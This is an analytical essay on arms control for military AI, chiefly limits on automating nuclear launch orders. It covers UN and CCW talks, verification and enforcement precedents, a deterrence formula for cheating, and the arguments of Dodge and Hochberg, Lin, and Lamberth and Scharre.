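Most diplomacy on military AI concerns conventional weapons. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. For more than ten years its members have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) points out that not all of these weapons use AI.

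The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Delegates agreed that a group of government experts should spend two years developing an instrument, but left open whether it would be legally binding. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude a binding one by the end of 2026, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). Procedural disputes also prevented the conference from reviewing how states carry out existing rules.

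Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A month earlier in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which can decide by vote, 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument. Supporters could leave the convention and negotiate among themselves, as governments did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, but the states that opposed binding rules would probably stay out.

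None of this covers nuclear command directly, but the experts have worked on wording that nuclear negotiators would also need. Bruun and colleagues report that in 2025 most states in the group supported the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" but disagreed on its legal force. Austria and Pakistan thought the laws of war already require such control, while the United States considered the phrase useful guidance on how to comply with those laws. India and Israel were among the states with reservations, including about whether the phrase would apply to a weapon's design as well as its use. A negotiator writing rules for warning software would face the same question, because engineers make many of the important choices long before a crisis.

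The UN's separate process on military AI is at an earlier stage. In a 2025 report, Guterres urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans will make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and recommended a dedicated process for military AI. Only 31 member states had sent him their views, compared with 73 for his 2024 report on autonomous weapons. In response, the Assembly planned three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, open to companies and researchers as well as governments.

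The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started, take place outside the UN. The first summit, in 2023, set up an independent commission, which published its guidance in September 2025. The third summit took place in February 2026 after a postponement. States told Guterres that such initiatives are useful, but some worried that they divide the work and could undermine talks that include all states. The summits can spread good practice among militaries that want it, but they have no inspectors and no procedure for complaints.

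### From suspicion to response

Suppose a defector tells American officials that engineers have connected a Chinese planning centre to launch-order equipment, in breach of an agreement. The United States would first raise the allegation privately in a joint commission, where China might reply that the cable carries only status reports from the equipment to the centre. If the Americans were not convinced, they could demand a short-notice inspection of the site, with the encryption machines covered. Under a two-party treaty, each government would then decide for itself whether there had been a violation. Members of a larger treaty could vote on the question, or have a technical panel establish the facts and leave the verdict to governments. The response could range from a deadline for removing the cable to sanctions or withdrawal from the agreement.

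These steps have sometimes worked. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, although the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. The United States complained in the treaty's consultative commission, and the Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space. The United States then refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons while the violation continued. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the breach, and the Soviet Union then dismantled the radar.

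In 2014 Washington publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. The two sides discussed it in the treaty's commission, but Russia denied the charge, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Moscow, which had given up a radar in the 1980s to get the next treaty, apparently did not think by 2019 that keeping the INF Treaty was worth giving up a missile.

Limits on automating nuclear command would also be hard to enforce by threatening to retaliate in kind. When one side exceeds a limit on missiles, the other can build more too, and the fear of that response helps keep both within the limit. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars between states in which violations of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other. But if one country automated its launch orders, a rival that did the same would add a second source of accidental war, so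 its threat to do so would not be very believable. Negotiators would need some other penalty, such as suspending technical cooperation or restricting trade.

The UN Security Council could not enforce an agreement against its permanent members, the five recognised nuclear powers, because each has a veto. If one of them were found in violation, any enforcement would depend on other governments acting outside the Council.

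### When cheating pays

A government tempted to cheat can compare what it might gain with what it might lose. Let *p* be the chance of detection, *L* the loss if others catch it and *G* the gain if they do not. Cheating does not pay, on average, if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

Rearranging gives *p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*). With *G* = 10 and *L* = 5, the chance of detection must exceed 10/15, or two thirds. Five independent inspections, each with a one-in-five chance of exposing the breach, would be just enough, because their combined chance of detection is about 67 per cent. If the gain were only 1, the threshold would fall to one sixth, and one such inspection would be enough.

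Weak inspections can support a rule against something that states don't much want. Most leaders would gain little by letting software issue launch orders, because they want to keep that power themselves. They might gain a great deal from software that finds an enemy's submarines, so a rule against it would need a very high chance of detecting violations.

The formula assumes that a state caught cheating loses the whole gain. If it keeps half, then with the same numbers, detection takes away 5 and leaves it 5, so it never ends up worse off than if it had complied, even if inspectors catch it every time. A military that removed forbidden software after using it for three years would keep much of what it had learned.

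False accusations also make violations harder to deter. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state one time in ten, and that state suffers the same loss as a guilty one, complying carries an average loss of 0.5. The chance of catching a real violation would then have to exceed 70 per cent to deter it.

The loss *L* is also uncertain, because other governments decide after a breach whether to impose it, and sanctions usually hurt those who impose them. Not every breach begins with a calculation. A contractor might connect the wrong computers without telling anyone. A frightened government might automate because it believes its rival has already done so. It would then be comparing cheating with being disarmed, rather than with a safe peace.

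### The case against an agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose AI arms control altogether. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They expect that the rule of law would make the United States comply with a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody in China did. They also think China trails in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, so a treaty that slowed everyone else would help it catch up. They believe China's 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization is also meant to help it catch up.

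Dodge and Hochberg consider verification almost impossible because the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. They disclose that Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the part of the article containing this argument, based on a conversation with one of them. They would rather deny China advanced chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access, and cite estimates that this leverage has a half-life of five to ten years.

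The history they cite supports only part of this. By their own account, the other powers knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the political will to respond. Germany lost almost nothing by being caught, so better inspectors would not have saved the treaty. The Soviet Union built a huge biological weapons programme under a treaty with no inspectors, but destroyed the missiles it had declared under the INF Treaty while American inspectors watched. It seems to have complied better where it expected to be caught, though it may also have valued those missiles less than its biological weapons.

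Their point about catching up applies to limits on AI development, but a rule that keeps planning computers disconnected from launch equipment would not slow either country's research. Unequal enforcement is a more serious objection, since China has never accepted inspections of its nuclear arsenal. If a statute bound the American president but only a promise bound the Chinese leader, they would be taking different risks. A treaty could reduce the difference by taking effect in stages, with each new American obligation beginning only after inspectors had confirmed that China was meeting one of its own.

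Denying China technology also requires someone to check compliance. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe a fraud case in Singapore over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Closing those routes would mean tracking chips, which is much of what compute monitoring would do. Permanent denial would also remove a possible penalty, because the United States could not threaten to withhold chips it was already withholding.

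Lin (2025), a researcher at Stanford University, is just as doubtful about verification in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* but does not reject international discussion. He argues that satellites cannot detect software and that a determined adversary could disguise the purpose of code even from inspectors who read it. He concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

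He is right about decision support and about the software his argument starts with, which helps one state find and destroy another's forces. Nobody is likely to get access to a navy's submarine-hunting programs. But his conclusion should not extend to rules about equipment, because an inspector can trace a cable at a declared site without reading any code, and the Nitze standard does not require high confidence about every computer.

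Lin wants each state to limit itself. He considers an application less risky when:

- mistakes have small consequences;
- companies already do something similar;
- people have time to review the output;
- there is a clear right answer to compare it with;
- the rest of the system can work without the AI;
- something independent can stop the worst effects of a failure.

Using AI to predict when a missile part will wear out does well on this list, while using it to recommend a course of action in war does badly. A rival cannot see whether a state follows the list's advice, but following it would reduce accidents even if nobody is watching. A system whose AI can be separated from the rest would also be easier to inspect if governments later agreed to inspections.

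### The case for narrow bans

Lamberth and Scharre are more hopeful about limits on particular uses. They argue that states accept limits when a weapon seems more horrible than useful, and that limits last when the rule is clear, states can comply and check that others do, and few countries have to agree. States have largely given up chemical weapons but not nuclear ones, which cause far more suffering, because nuclear weapons are too valuable to the states that have them.

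By these tests, a ban on letting machines order nuclear launches looks promising. It forbids something that leaders fear and have little use for, the rule is fairly simple, and only the nine nuclear-armed states need to accept it. A ban on AI in early warning looks much less promising, because militaries expect to benefit from using AI there and governments disagree about what counts as AI.

Verification is the weakest part of the case, as Lamberth and Scharre partly concede. They accept that limits on AI in nuclear command "would likely not be observable by an adversary", so they discuss alternatives to watching from outside, including intrusive inspections and fixing the required code in hardware that nobody can rewrite, such as read-only memory. They also warn that, under continuous monitoring, a military that updated its software just before a war, perhaps only to make it work better,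 could trigger an alert that the other side took for a breach.

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is an encouraging precedent. It bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, whatever their power, and governments agreed on it before armies relied on such weapons. Lamberth and Scharre judge it a success so far. A rule on launch orders could likewise forbid a purpose rather than a technology, which would keep it relevant as software changes. But armies could fight without blinding lasers, whereas a country that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may see no substitute for automatic retaliation.

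### Norms without inspectors

The laser ban has no inspectors, and some supporters of human-control pledges argue that a norm can change behaviour without them. A public commitment may strengthen cautious officials in internal arguments and make contractors and allies reluctant to help break it. Lamberth and Scharre offer some support for this view, finding that an agreement's legal status seems to have little effect on whether it succeeds. The United States and the Soviet Union showed restraint in deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without a formal agreement, while the legal ban on poison gas failed in the First World War.

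They attribute most such restraint to the fear that an opponent will respond in kind. That restraint is therefore a poor guide to nuclear command software, which the opponent cannot see. A better comparison is a promise that a state would want to keep anyway. Each nuclear power has its own reasons to keep software from starting a war, so a shared pledge mainly has to stop governments from persuading themselves to drop that precaution.

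The mine ban suggests that states might abandon such a pledge when they feel threatened. Most of the world joined the ban, which requires no routine inspections. In 2025, however, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave because they thought they might need mines to defend themselves. They gave months of notice, as the treaty requires. But a government that came to fear a strike on its leaders could secretly connect its launch equipment to a computer, and without verification its rivals would have no warning.
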